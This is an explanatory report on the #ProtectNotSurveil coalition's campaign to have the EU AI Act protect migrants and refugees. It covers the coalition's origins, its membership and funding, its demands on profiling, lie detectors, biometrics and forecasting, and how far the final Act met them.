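# The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition on the EU AI Act: formation, membership and work

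## How the coalition came together, 2020 to February 2023

#ProtectNotSurveil is a coalition of digital rights, migrant rights and anti-racism organisations, with a few academics among its members. It campaigned for the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) to protect migrants, refugees and asylum seekers from harmful uses of AI. Four organisations launched its website on 9 February 2023, while the European Parliament was working out which uses of AI the law should ban. The alliance behind the website was older than the name. It had grown out of a working group on migration inside a much larger coalition of civil-society organisations, which European Digital Rights (EDRi) has coordinated since 2020.

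EDRi, Access Now, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) and the Refugee Law Lab led the launch. EDRi is a network of organisations, experts and academics that defends digital rights across Europe, and Access Now works on digital rights internationally. PICUM brings together groups that defend the rights of people without residence papers. The Refugee Law Lab, a joint project of the Centre for Refugee Studies and Osgoode Hall Law School in Canada, studies how new legal technologies affect refugees and other displaced people. Statewatch, a London charity that has monitored state power and civil liberties since 1991, took part in the earlier drafting.

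The coalition calls those it wants to protect "people on the move", a collective term for migrants, asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented people. Its campaign page, *EU #Protect Not Surveil*, calls the term imperfect because some of these people have lived in the EU for a long time.

### The AI Act and what its first draft did about migration

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 5 lists prohibited practices, and Annex III lists many of the high-risk systems by purpose. Companies may sell high-risk systems and authorities may use them, but the provider must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. Some lower-risk uses, such as chatbots, require little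 more than telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

Much of the later argument was about which tier each border technology belonged in. A ban prohibits a practice, a high-risk listing allows it under supervision, and a use on neither list is subject to neither the ban nor the supervision.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents national governments, then each settled on an amended version before negotiating a common text. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online, and the two reached a deal that December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Parliament and Council have since amended it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July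 2026. In 2022 the campaigners put most of their effort into the Parliament, where the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) committees shared responsibility for the bill.

The Commission's draft did not ignore migration. Kilpatrick and Jones (2022), in *A clear and present danger*, a briefing for Statewatch, list the four uses in migration, asylum and border control that it classed as high-risk:

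- detecting a person's emotional state;
- assessing whether someone entering the EU poses a security, health or irregular-migration risk;
- checking whether travel documents are genuine;
- helping officials to examine asylum, visa and residence applications.

None of the draft's four bans was specific to migration. They covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's age or disability, social scoring, and real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people by their faces or other bodily features. The biometric ban was the most relevant to border control, but it applied only to law enforcement and had three exceptions. Kilpatrick and Jones concluded that it left the same technology available for migration, asylum and border management.

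Neither list included predictive analytics, in this context software that forecasts migration movements, or surveillance systems that detect people at a border without identifying them. EDRi's *Regulating Migration Tech* (2022) explained why tools that make no decisions about individuals are still a concern: a forecast of where people will try to cross can help a border force push them back before they can claim asylum.

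Article 83 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* exempted AI components of the EU's large databases on foreign nationals if the components came into service before the Act had applied for one year. These databases included the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. The exemption also covered the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which the EU was building to screen visa-free travellers before they set out. It would lapse if a change in the laws governing these systems significantly altered the design or purpose of the AI.

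So the exemption had a cut-off date, which the campaigners' shorter summaries tended to omit. It was still wide, because a system finished before that date would have stayed outside the Act until someone changed it significantly. Two of the exempted databases were to carry out a kind of risk assessment that the Commission's own draft classed as high-risk. According to Kilpatrick and Jones, data-mining tools in ETIAS and the Visa Information System would analyse past applications, figures on overstays and refusals, and warnings from national authorities to generate "screening rules". The rules would then use shared traits to flag travellers whom no authority had heard of.

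### From a report to a working group

The coalition started from research that predates the draft law. Petra Molnar, then a Mozilla fellow working with EDRi, began a year-long study of migration technology in October 2019. *Technological Testing Grounds* (Molnar, 2020) draws on interviews with more than 40 refugees, asylum seekers and other people on the move in Brussels and Greece, and on 35 meetings and interviews with civil society, officials, companies and academics. According to Computer Weekly, it was published on 9 November 2020.

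Molnar argued that borders are convenient places to experiment with new systems because officials there have wide discretion, the companies that build the systems can invoke trade secrecy, and the people on whom they are tried have few ways to complain. The report's examples range from forecasts of people's movements across the Mediterranean to automated decisions on immigration applications and AI lie detectors. Molnar wanted governments to freeze new automated decision systems until existing ones complied with human rights law, and to draw "red lines" around uses too harmful to allow. The report also criticised the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, the forerunner of the AI Act, for using broad "high risk" categories without examining AI's effects in migration.

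Molnar could not do in-person research until the summer of 2020 because of the pandemic, and presented the report as initial analysis. Its interviews record how people experienced border technology, but they cannot show how often a given system makes errors.

Staff of EDRi, Statewatch, Privacy International and the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis edited the report, and the academic Jan Tobias Muehlberg was one of its reviewers. All of them later appear among the coalition's members, which is partly why the report mattered to the coalition. The introduction also criticises their own field, digital rights, for not engaging enough with migration and for having at best "tokenized" migrants and the groups close to them.

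The organisers are the main source for how the migration working group began. The European AI & Society Fund, a grant-making body, interviewed four of them after the AI Act had passed, and published the conversation as *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*. Sarah Chander, who was at EDRi during the campaign, recalled that EDRi began assembling the wider AI Act coalition in 2020, before the Commission had published anything. While building it, the organisers decided that migration needed its own group, so they followed up Molnar's research by forming a working group called "AI migration". It collected cases of harm in Europe, drafted joint amendments to the Act and lobbied for them.

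Chander gave no date for the group's first meeting, and there may not have been a clear one. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now remembered that the work was still improvised at the end of 2021, when the organisations began writing their recommendations on the Act. They met ad hoc and had no fixed group of regular contributors.

Rodelli said that as the work went on, it became clearer that they had to organise deliberately, for two reasons. The first was how the law was structured. Migration is affected by the Act's provisions on transparency, industry, public authorities and "sandboxes" (schemes in which developers test systems under a regulator's supervision), even though it can look like a single use of AI covered by a line or two in an annex. The amendments the group later published support this. They addressed the preamble, the list of bans, the list of high-risk uses and the exemption for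 databases, and a group that dealt only with, say, facial recognition would have had no reason to cover all of these.

The other reason was resistance from EU policymakers and some fellow digital rights campaigners, who, according to Rodelli, argued that migration was "not a digital rights issue" and not a priority for the AI Act. Rodelli named nobody, and the interview gives only the organisers' side. But Molnar had made much the same complaint about the field in 2020, well before there was a coalition to justify. The evidence about policymakers is firmer. According to EDRi, the two parliamentary committees' first draft report on the Act, published in April 2022, contained no amendments specific to migration.

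Chander and Alyna Smith of PICUM described the organisers' aims for a standing group in less legal terms. Chander said much of the work went into sharing knowledge and getting to know one another across the "silos" in which NGOs operate. Smith was proud that, as well as coordinating their separate lobbying, they had taken the time to agree on an analysis of what they were up against. Ad hoc meetings would probably not have produced that shared analysis.

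### Amendments, an open letter and a website

The group published its first joint document on the law, Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022), on 9 May 2022. Five organisations drafted it and three more supported it. It proposed eight changes to the Commission's text, including adding new bans to Article 5 and extending the Act to the large databases. The timing followed the Parliament's calendar, as the committees' draft report was less than three weeks old and members had until 1 June to propose amendments. EDRi's *The AI Act* (2022) publicised this deadline later in May.

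The organisations publicised the amendments in something close to a small campaign. EDRi published an explanatory post on the same day, saying the recommendations "were developed in coalition". Statewatch (2022) published its own version, with an invitation to an online event on 16 May. PICUM also published the text, and its *Regulating migration tech* credits Chander with the original writing. Statewatch also published the briefing by Kilpatrick and Jones to accompany the amendments.

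The later name first appears in these same days, in Access Now's post *The EU AI Act*. The post sums up the joint amendments in three steps. The third is the abolition of Article 83, and its heading includes the words "Protect, don't surveil, people on the move". Access Now's own listing dates the post to 12 May 2022. The content fits that date, because the post bases its proposals on the amendments of 9 May, while the Parliament was still amending the text. The phrase was therefore in use almost nine months before it became a hashtag, though at that point it referred to one article of the draft and was not yet the name of anything.

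On 6 December 2022 the group went public on a larger scale. EDRi's *Civil society calls for the EU AI act to better protect people* (2022) presented an open letter backed by 195 organisations and individuals. EDRi, Access Now, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab led the letter. The Council adopted its position on the Act that same day, but the letter was aimed at the Parliament. Statewatch's *The EU Artifical Intelligence Act must protect people on the move* describes it as coming in the run-up to votes there. The supporters EDRi thanked for their help included most of the organisations, and all three individual academics, that the coalition would later list as members.

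Nine weeks later, on 9 February 2023, the same four organisations launched the campaign website. Access Now announced it as the "new #ProtectNotSurveil coalition website", a source of information for policymakers and anyone else following the Act. The Parliament was negotiating over Article 5 that week, and Rodelli called on the lead negotiators to "actually protect, not surveil, people on the move". EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2023) used the hashtag as the name of a campaign that readers could join and as a demand to the EU. On the day the website launched, the name therefore referred to a slogan, a campaign and a group of organisations.

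Rodelli told the European AI & Society Fund that the organisers chose the name to shift the priorities of EU policymaking and to "reclaim the narrative" about what protection and safety mean. Governments commonly justify border surveillance as protection. The name contrasts surveillance with protection, meaning protection of the person crossing. Rodelli also described it as a permanent call to the EU institutions, not tied to the AI Act, which helps explain why it could outlast the negotiations.

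### When the coalition began

The alliance formed before February 2023, when its name, website and public campaign were launched. The organisers had a working group by the end of 2021, though it may have met only loosely. By 9 May 2022, nine months before the launch, Access Now, EDRi and PICUM had signed a detailed set of amendments with Statewatch and the Migration and Technology Monitor, a project that Molnar and colleagues had launched alongside the 2020 report. By December 2022, the four organisations that would lead the launch were leading the open letter.

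Before the launch, a member of the Parliament would have seen the group as a row of logos under a document, or as "civil society". With the launch, the group gained its own name, a site that collected its arguments, artwork by the illustrator Vidushi Yadav, and a way for others to sign up. The name also distinguished it from the wider AI Act coalition, in which migration was one subject among many.

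EDRi's launch post repeated the May 2022 demands on high-risk systems and on Article 83 almost word for word, and its proposed bans came from the same list. The group was still not a formal body with a fixed membership. Four organisations led it, as they had in December, and others supported it. In short, the coalition formed gradually between 2020 and 2022, as a working group within EDRi's wider alliance, and took its public name on 9 February 2023.

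## Who belonged to the coalition and who did what

When the European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, #ProtectNotSurveil listed 15 organisations and three academics as members. Much higher membership figures also circulate, because far more groups signed its best-known letter or subscribed to its newsletter than did the regular work. The coalition's website and joint statements contain no charter, admission rules or voting procedure, so the credits on its documents are the best evidence of who belonged and in what role.

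### Coordinators, members and supporters

A few coordinating organisations led the coalition, which also had a longer list of members. Many other groups only signed a particular statement. On its website, the coalition also claims a looser following of more than 300 "supporters", who get the newsletter, back joint initiatives and come to events. The site does not list their names, so outsiders cannot check the figure or tell how many are organisations.

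The joint texts use "support" in a narrower sense. The open letter of December 2022 had four drafters and came "with the support of" nine more organisations and three academics, all of whom also signed it. The academics were Derya Ozkul of Oxford's Refugee Studies Centre, Jan Tobias Muehlberg of KU Leuven and Niovi Vavoula, a specialist in migration and security law at Queen Mary University of London.

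The table below compares the credits on five documents. Four have firm dates, but the organisers' interview with the European AI & Society Fund is undated. In it, the Fund describes the EU's Migration Pact, a package of asylum and border laws, as recently passed, and Access Now dates the coalition's statement on the Pact to 10 April 2024. In the Fund's index of posts, apparently listed newest first, the interview chronologically follows the annual report for 2023 and shortly precedes an account of a summit held on 11 June. That puts the interview between April and June 2024.

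The Border Violence Monitoring Network (BVMN) collects testimony about pushbacks, and the European Network Against Racism (ENAR) is a network of anti-racism groups. EuroMed Rights links about 70 organisations around the Mediterranean. ECNL is the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, and Equinox is a racial justice initiative. A dash in the table means the document does not name the organisation in any role.

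| | Amendments, May 2022 | Open letter, December 2022 | Website launch, February 2023 | Statement, March 2024 | Interview, spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now, EDRi, PICUM | drafters | drafters | leaders | members | core group |
| Refugee Law Lab | – | drafter | leader | member | member |
| Migration and Technology Monitor | drafter | – | – | – | – |
| Statewatch | drafter | supporter | – | member | member |
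| ECNL, Privacy International | supporters | supporters | – | members | members |
| European Disability Forum | supporter | – | – | – | – |
| Amnesty International, BVMN, ENAR, EuroMed Rights, Homo Digitalis | – | supporters | – | members | members |
| Ozkul, Muehlberg, Vavoula | – | supporters | – | members | members |
| Avaaz | – | supporter | – | – | – |
| AlgorithmWatch | – | signatory | – | member | member |
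| Digitalcourage | – | signatory | – | member | – |
| Equinox | – | – | – | member | core group |

Access Now, EDRi and PICUM led throughout. Statewatch helped to draft the amendments but was only a supporter of the letter seven months later. It remained involved, and in February 2025 its *Digital and migrant rights groups call for "full rejection"* described it as a member that had "supported the drafting" of a new coalition paper. If "supported" meant the same in 2022, a supporter of the letter may have done a fair amount of work on its text.

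The Refugee Law Lab joined the drafters in December 2022, probably because Petra Molnar's part in the work continued under its name, although no document states this. The May amendments list the Migration and Technology Monitor as a drafter, but Access Now, describing the same amendments a few days later, named Molnar instead. Molnar had helped to found the Monitor and also worked at the Refugee Law Lab.

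Equinox probably joined by a similar route. Sarah Chander spoke for EDRi on the 2022 letter and the 2023 launch, and was still on EDRi's staff in September 2023. By the time of the interview, Chander was director of Equinox, and the Fund described the core group as "including" Chander, Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi, Caterina Rodelli of Access Now and Alyna Smith of PICUM. Equinox did its own work on EU migration policy, so it might have joined anyway. None of the four was from the Refugee Law Lab, but the word "including" means the core group may have had other members.

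The order of names in the member lists also hints at who was in charge. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent* (2024) ends with a list that puts Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, Equinox and the Refugee Law Lab first, followed by the other ten organisations in alphabetical order. The Fund's list also puts these five first. Equinox had probably become a fifth coordinating organisation by then, though the Fund named only the original four in October 2023.

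The documents do not explain other changes. Avaaz, an international campaigning organisation, supported the 2022 letter but is missing from both 2024 lists. The European Disability Forum supported the amendments but did not sign the letter. AlgorithmWatch and the German digital rights group Digitalcourage signed the letter and later became members. Digitalcourage is missing from the Fund's list, weeks or at most a few months after the coalition had included it. It may have left, or someone may have copied an older list.

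### How many signed the December 2022 letter

Published totals of the letter's signatories differ, almost entirely because some copies have a shorter list of names. Access Now's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* lists 165 numbered organisations and 30 individuals, which add up to the 195 that EDRi announced. The 2022 copy on Amnesty International's Belgian website lists 163 organisations and 29 individuals, or 192 in total, and Statewatch published the same shorter list.

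Access Now's list of signatories has three more entries than the shorter version. Two are additional signatories, the campaign Abolish Frontex and Vicki Squire, a professor at the University of Warwick. The third appears because Access Now split "In-Exile and Refugees Solidarity movement", a single line in the shorter list, into two entries.

The longer list includes the Center for Muslim Rights in Denmark and the Mexican digital rights group R3D twice each. It also lists Catalina Quiroz-Niño, who appears to be a person, as an organisation. Removing the repeats and counting Quiroz-Niño as an individual leaves 162 organisations and 31 people, or 193 signatories in all.

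The signatories' own announcements added to the confusion:

- Access Now counted the four drafters "and 163 civil society organisations and 29 individuals", although the drafters were already among the 163.
- Privacy International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* reported that it had joined "192 organisations", which turned 29 people into organisations.
- AlgorithmWatch's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* had it right for the shorter list, with 191 organisations and individuals besides itself.

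By the launch in February 2023, Access Now was writing of "nearly 200 organisations", a figure that began as the number of signatures on one letter. In October the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) credited the #ProtectNotSurveil campaign with mobilising "200 organisations & academics", presumably the same count rounded, which made the number of signatures look like the size of the campaign.

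The count of 193 signatories measures how many groups were willing to endorse one letter at one moment. It gives Amnesty International the same weight as a small volunteer group, and some signatories overlap, since both EDRi and its member Homo Digitalis signed. Only 16 of the 193 are credited with drafting or supporting the letter, while the other 177 just signed it.

The list of signatories is better evidence of reach. It includes sex workers' organisations, a British union of app drivers and couriers, the grant-maker Open Society Foundations, and groups from South Africa, Jordan and Nigeria. Reach within the EU was uneven. Eighteen organisations listed Spain as their country and 16 listed only Greece, compared with two for Poland and one for Hungary. Poland and Hungary also have external EU borders where migration is a bitter political issue.

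### The division of labour

The coordinating organisations wrote the joint texts and spoke for them in public. The credits show that they did the writing at least up to the launch, but the coalition described its March 2024 statement as a collective work and named no drafters. Rodelli supplied the quotations for Access Now's press releases, and Chander was the contact on EDRi's posts. According to the European AI & Society Fund, PICUM and EDRi also wrote a joint article for Euronews as the Parliament's vote approached. The organisers said they ran joint advocacy, but the documents do not record which organisation met which politicians.

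Members also contributed research, which they mostly published under their own names. The clearest example is the Statewatch briefing by Kilpatrick and Jones. Its recommendations largely match the May 2022 amendments, but it also describes the border systems that EU bodies and national governments were developing, traces their public funding and identifies the institutions negotiating the Act. Statewatch released a dataset with it, and put EU spending on border AI at more than €340 million. The briefing was probably the most useful of these documents for campaigners trying to persuade members of the Parliament that the gaps in the draft mattered in practice.

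BVMN contributed testimony from the borders. EDRi's *EU must ban AI uses against people on the move* (2023), the post that launched the campaign, cites 33 testimonies the network had recorded since 2017 about border forces using drones to find and catch people in pushbacks. The network estimated that these operations affected 1,004 people. The same research found cases in 15 countries, ten of them in the EU, where new technologies had helped authorities make migrants and human rights defenders disappear.

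EDRi cited these figures as evidence for "digital pushbacks", in which AI predicts and intercepts people's movements, but they show only that witnesses repeatedly described drones in pushbacks. They don't give a rate, because the network can only count the people it manages to interview. A drone that a border guard steers by hand also need not involve any AI. A forecasting system would leave few traces that a person on the ground could report, which may be why the campaign had better evidence about drones.

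Vavoula contributed legal analysis, and this work informed the drafting before Vavoula was named in any credit. The amendments published by Access Now cite at least four of Vavoula's works. They use one to explain how ETIAS sorts travellers into risk profiles, and another to support the objection that such profiling judges people by fixed characteristics such as nationality rather than by their actions. The drafters also drew on Vavoula's article about the Commission's proposal when they argued against AI lie detectors. It is unknown whether Vavoula also advised them directly in May 2022, though the credit for support that December makes it plausible.

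PICUM was particularly valuable to the coalition for its network. The Fund reported that PICUM supplied its EU and national partners with evidence on how technology affects migrants, and discussed with its own members the use of drones and social media analysis in labour inspections. Those discussions were not specifically about the AI Act, but they connected the coalition to organisations that deal with undocumented people every day. A digital rights group would have struggled to build that connection in the time available.

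As well as addressing lawmakers, Access Now organised a letter, signed by 19 organisations, asking the EU-funded ITFLOWS consortium to stop developing tools that forecast migration movements. The consortium could have done this without waiting for a law. The Fund attributes the letter to Access Now and not to #ProtectNotSurveil, and it is probably best to do the same. But the tools were the kind of predictive analytics that the coalition wanted the Act to restrict.

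Homo Digitalis filed complaints with regulators. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024), complaints it brought with allies led the Greek data protection authority to fine the country's migration ministry €175,000. EuroMed Rights concentrated on the technology that the EU pays for in countries such as Libya, Tunisia and Egypt. Both groups worked independently, and there is no sign that anyone assigned them these tasks. The coalition could draw on the results, and its website collects reports by several members.

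### Money and migrant-led groups

The European AI & Society Fund paid for part of this work through grants to individual members. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, EDRi, ENAR and PICUM were all in its first group of grantees, which began work in 2021. In 2024 it renewed or extended its support for six organisations on the coalition's member lists, until December 2025:

| Member | Grant |
|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | €165,607 |
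| EDRi | €160,000 |
| PICUM | €151,800 |
| ENAR | €130,735 |
| EuroMed Rights | €80,500 |
| Homo Digitalis | €72,450 |

The total of about €761,000 covers the six organisations' wider work on AI, from checking the risks of online platforms to training anti-racism groups, rather than #ProtectNotSurveil alone. Only the description of PICUM's grant mentions the coalition by name, as one task among several. Access Now was not among the organisations whose grants were renewed that year. The coalition's own running costs, especially for staff time, are not public.

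The grants may have mattered most to the migrant rights and anti-racism groups. The Fund reported that its money allowed PICUM and ENAR to make AI a priority, and that ENAR hired an officer to work on it. A funder has reason to present its grants as decisive, and the Fund based its report on what grantees had told it. But the claim fits the organisers' account of how hard it was to get anyone to treat migration and digital rights as a single subject.

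ENAR had the same difficulty at national level. It held meetings in Greece and Croatia to interest anti-racism groups in AI, and the main lesson from Greece was that migration and digital rights groups needed to talk to each other more. ENAR also found that technical language could drive away the communities it represents, and tried to start from subjects its members already knew.

In the 2024 interview, Chander said the organisers wanted to expand the coalition so that it would be "accountable and useful to grassroots and migrant led movements", but that they had a long way to go. They hoped to build closer ties with two groups in particular, the Greek Forum of Migrants and International Women* Space. Both had signed the open letter in December 2022, but some sixteen months later neither was on the member list.

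## What the joint statements asked for and what the law adopted

The coalition put its demands to the European Parliament in three rounds, in May 2022, December 2022 and February 2023. The first round was the most detailed. In the eight amendments that Access Now published that May, the drafters wanted the Act's preamble to tie border AI to refugee law, above all to non-refoulement, the rule that states may not return people to a country where they face torture or other serious harm. They proposed bans on:

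- individual risk profiling in migration;
- AI lie detectors;
- forecasts whose purpose is to stop people from moving;
- remote biometric identification in public places;
- biometric systems that sort people in public places or in a discriminatory way.

They proposed expanding the high-risk list to include other kinds of risk assessment, migration forecasting in general, biometric identification, border surveillance and tools that assess the evidence in asylum claims. The eighth amendment would have ended the Article 83 exemption for the EU's databases.

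The open letter of December 2022, also on Access Now's site, arranged the demands in four groups: bans, a longer high-risk list, an end to the exemption, and transparency and redress. The last group, which was new, would require authorities to publish an assessment of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to register every use of AI in migration in the public EU database. It would also allow people affected, or organisations acting for them, to complain. The letter also asked for a ban on remote biometric identification at borders and "in and around detention facilities". The May wording would probably not have covered detention centres, because they are not open to the public.

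The February 2023 campaign's four main demands, as Access Now listed them, were bans on predictive analytics used to prevent migration, automated risk assessment and profiling, lie detectors and other emotion-reading technology, and remote biometric identification at borders and detention sites.

### Why bans and not safeguards

The drafters argued that transparency and good data could not fix risk profiling, because judging people by traits such as nationality is itself wrong. Removing sensitive data does not help much, since a person's address can serve as a proxy for ethnicity. The drafters added that travellers cannot see or challenge the criteria, and cannot freely consent to handing over data if they have no choice.

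The complaint about secrecy supports better safeguards rather than a ban, since a law could force authorities to disclose their criteria. The objection to the method does support a ban, but it also applies to many practices that don't involve AI. EU visa rules treat people differently by nationality, and an officer using a paper list of risk indicators makes the same inference as the software.

The drafters' own cases can be used to argue both for and against a ban. In 2020, after a legal challenge, the UK Home Office suspended an algorithm that sorted visa applications. That same year, the Italian data protection authority ordered Como to suspend facial recognition cameras near its railway station, where the town expected to find irregular migrants. Existing law was enough to stop both systems, but only after they were in place, whereas a ban would have made them unlawful from the start.

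Predictive analytics is the hardest of the four to define a ban for. The coalition wanted forecasts treated as high-risk in general and banned when their purpose was to stop migration. But the same forecast can serve both a permitted purpose and a banned one. The EU asylum agency was exploring a tool that would use past arrivals, social media and asylum outcomes to predict pressure on national asylum systems, and a border force could use the same predictions to place its patrols. The AI Act classifies most systems by the purpose their provider intends, and no provider would state that its system was intended for pushbacks.

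The drafters also argued that using forecasts to prevent movement undermines the right to seek asylum "by definition". That is true of a pushback, but a government could reply that guards can intercept a group and still let its members apply for asylum. Alyna Smith of PICUM argued more practically that forecasting tools often end up helping to push people back, whatever the original intention.

For border surveillance technology such as drones, the coalition asked only for high-risk status, not a ban. BVMN had gathered the testimonies about drones in pushbacks, yet its own Hope Barker said in PICUM's *AI Act*, a reaction to the committee vote of May 2023, that drones "are not inherently harmful" and should help with search and rescue.

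### What the Parliament adopted and what survived

The full Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The table compares the main demands with that position, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
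|---|---|---|
| Ban risk profiling | Bans predicting criminal or administrative offences from profiling; migration risk assessment stays high-risk | Bans only predicting crimes solely from profiling or personality; migration risk assessment stays high-risk |
| Ban predictive analytics used to stop migration | No ban; all migration forecasting high-risk | No ban and no high-risk listing |
| Ban lie detectors and emotion recognition | Bans inferring emotions in border management; keeps lawful polygraphs as high-risk | Bans inferring emotions only at work and in education; polygraphs high-risk |
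| Ban remote biometric identification at borders and detention sites | Bans real-time use in all public places | Bans real-time use in public places by law enforcement, with three exceptions; other uses high-risk |
| List border surveillance as high-risk | Listed | Listed, where it detects, recognises or identifies people |
| Bring EU databases under the Act | Existing AI components comply within four years of the Act's entry into force | Components in service before 2 August 2027 comply by 31 December 2030 |
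| Register migration uses publicly | Removes a secrecy rule for migration systems; deployers' entries summarise their impact assessments | Registration in a section closed to the public |

The Parliament's ban on profiling was titled "predictive policing", but it also covered administrative offences, which in some member states include irregular entry or stay. PICUM thought the ban covered some profiling of migrants. But the Parliament also kept assessments of "a risk of irregular immigration" on the high-risk list, so it is very unlikely to have meant to ban the screening planned for ETIAS. The final Act dropped administrative offences from the ban.

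The Parliament extended the Commission's proposed biometrics ban to border authorities by deleting the words that limited it to law enforcement, but the final text restored that limit. Its preamble also excludes prisons and border control from the definition of publicly accessible spaces, so the ban does not apply at the places the coalition had named.

The ban on biometric categorisation also became narrower. The Parliament's version covered any sensitive or protected characteristic. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023), a legal summary for the journal eucrim, lists citizenship status among these. PICUM expected the Parliament's version to stop software that checks whether asylum seekers' dialects match the regions they say they come from, which Germany has used since 2017. The final ban covers inferences about race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical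 beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, so it probably doesn't cover dialect software.

The Act met some less prominent requests, at least in part. Recital 60 rules out using AI to get around the Refugee Convention or to infringe non-refoulement. This is close to the first of the eight amendments, but a recital only guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own. Annex III now covers tools that assess the reliability of evidence in asylum and visa cases. Public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems, though they need not publish the result. People can complain to a regulator and can often ask for an explanation of a decision.

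The final Act's high-risk list also omits checks on whether travel documents are genuine, which the Commission's draft had included.

### The lie detector at the border

iBorderCtrl, the coalition's main example of an AI lie detector, was a project to speed up checks on non-EU travellers at land borders. Before the journey, an animated avatar would put a series of questions to the traveller. Software called the Automatic Deception Detection System would then calculate a probability of deceit from the traveller's words and tiny, involuntary movements.

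The May 2022 document objected that such systems rest on Western ideas of how honest people behave, that the science behind emotion recognition is in doubt, and that facial analysis tends to work less well on darker-skinned people and on women. Even Frontex, the EU's border agency, had called the performance of AVATAR, a similar American system, "dubious" because of the risk of bias.

A simple calculation shows why human oversight would be a weak remedy. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 travellers lie, and that the software catches 80% of liars but also flags 20% of honest people. These figures are invented, and they favour the software if the critics are right about the science. The software would flag 40 liars and 190 honest travellers for further questioning. About five in six of those flagged would have told the truth, so an officer would have to overrule most of its flags.

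The Parliament's ban would have covered much of this, though perhaps not all. It prohibited AI that infers "emotions" in "border management". Deceit is arguably an intention, not an emotion, and the Parliament's definition of an emotion recognition system listed emotions and intentions separately. An asylum interview at an office far from the border might not count as border management. The Parliament also kept "polygraphs and similar tools" on its list of high-risk uses in migration, which the law permits, and this suggests that the ban did not cover every lie detector.

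The final Article 5 bans emotion inference only in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Annex III lists emotion recognition (point 1) and polygraphs for migration authorities (point 7) as high-risk. The AI Act would therefore allow a finished version of iBorderCtrl if it met the high-risk requirements, including one on accuracy, and no other law forbade it. The makers of most systems on the migration list check their own compliance, but an emotion recognition system may need an outside assessor if its maker has not followed the EU's agreed standards.

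It is harder to say whether the Act covers the trial itself. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research but generally does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, and a research project at a working border crossing has features of both.

### Checking "A dangerous precedent"

After the Parliament's final vote in March 2024, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition argued that the Act had created a separate, weaker legal regime for police, migration and security authorities. Its main argument is sound, but it got several details wrong.

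Its least accurate claim is that the high-risk list leaves out biometric identification. Point 1 of that list, Annex III, covers *remote* biometric identification, and point 7 covers systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people in migration, asylum and border control, except for verifying travel documents. A hand-held scanner that compares a fingerprint with a database during an immigration check should fall under point 7 if it uses AI.

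The claim reflected a real narrowing of point 1. The Parliament's version had covered biometric identification in general, remote or not, and PICUM had welcomed this because police increasingly carry biometric scanners. The final text restored the word "remote", so a scanner used in an ordinary police check may be on neither list, even if the officer ends up checking someone's residence status.

The coalition was right that the Act omits forecasting tools and does not stop EU companies from exporting systems that are banned in the EU. The Parliament had tried to close the export gap by applying the Act to EU-based providers that sell banned systems abroad.

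On transparency, the coalition wrote that law enforcement and migration authorities are exempt from registering their systems in the public database. They do have to register, but in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. This gives regulators a list to work from, but journalists and asylum seekers still cannot see the entries.

The statement also described the national security exemption as "in essence a blanket exemption". The Act exempts systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, and its preamble states that a system also used for law enforcement or public security is covered. A government could still define national security too broadly, and outsiders would struggle to challenge this without knowing which systems exist.

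### The reasons for the exceptions

The official reasons are mostly about policing. In the 2021 proposal, the Commission argued that live facial recognition was justified in a few narrowly defined situations, such as a search for a missing child or an imminent terrorist attack, because the public interest outweighed the risks. When the Council announced the political deal in December 2023, it said the changes for law enforcement were meant to protect sensitive operational data and let the police keep using AI in vital work.

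The Act's preamble bases the national security exemption on the EU treaties, which leave that field to the member states. Its reasoning on migration is vaguer. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities may skip this step where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which the preamble justifies only by citing the "specificities" of their work.

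Confidentiality is a good reason to hide where a border force has put its cameras, but a much weaker reason to hide that a ministry uses software to assess visa applications. The preamble argues against emotion recognition because the science is doubtful, the technology is intrusive, and power is unequal at work and in education. Power is surely at least as unequal between an asylum seeker and a border guard, so the exception for borders is also hard to reconcile with the preamble's argument.

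The coalition blamed pressure from member states, law enforcement and the security industry, but gave no details. Individual governments' arguments are hard to trace. Organisations told the European AI & Society Fund that the Council's decision-making was opaque and largely closed to them.

### How much influence the coalition had

The Fund called the Parliament's new high-risk listings for border surveillance and forecasting a "particular achievement" of PICUM, EDRi, Access Now, ENAR and the whole coalition. It based this judgment on grantees' accounts of their own work. It also quoted EDRi as saying that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements", but EDRi meant the wider AI Act coalition.

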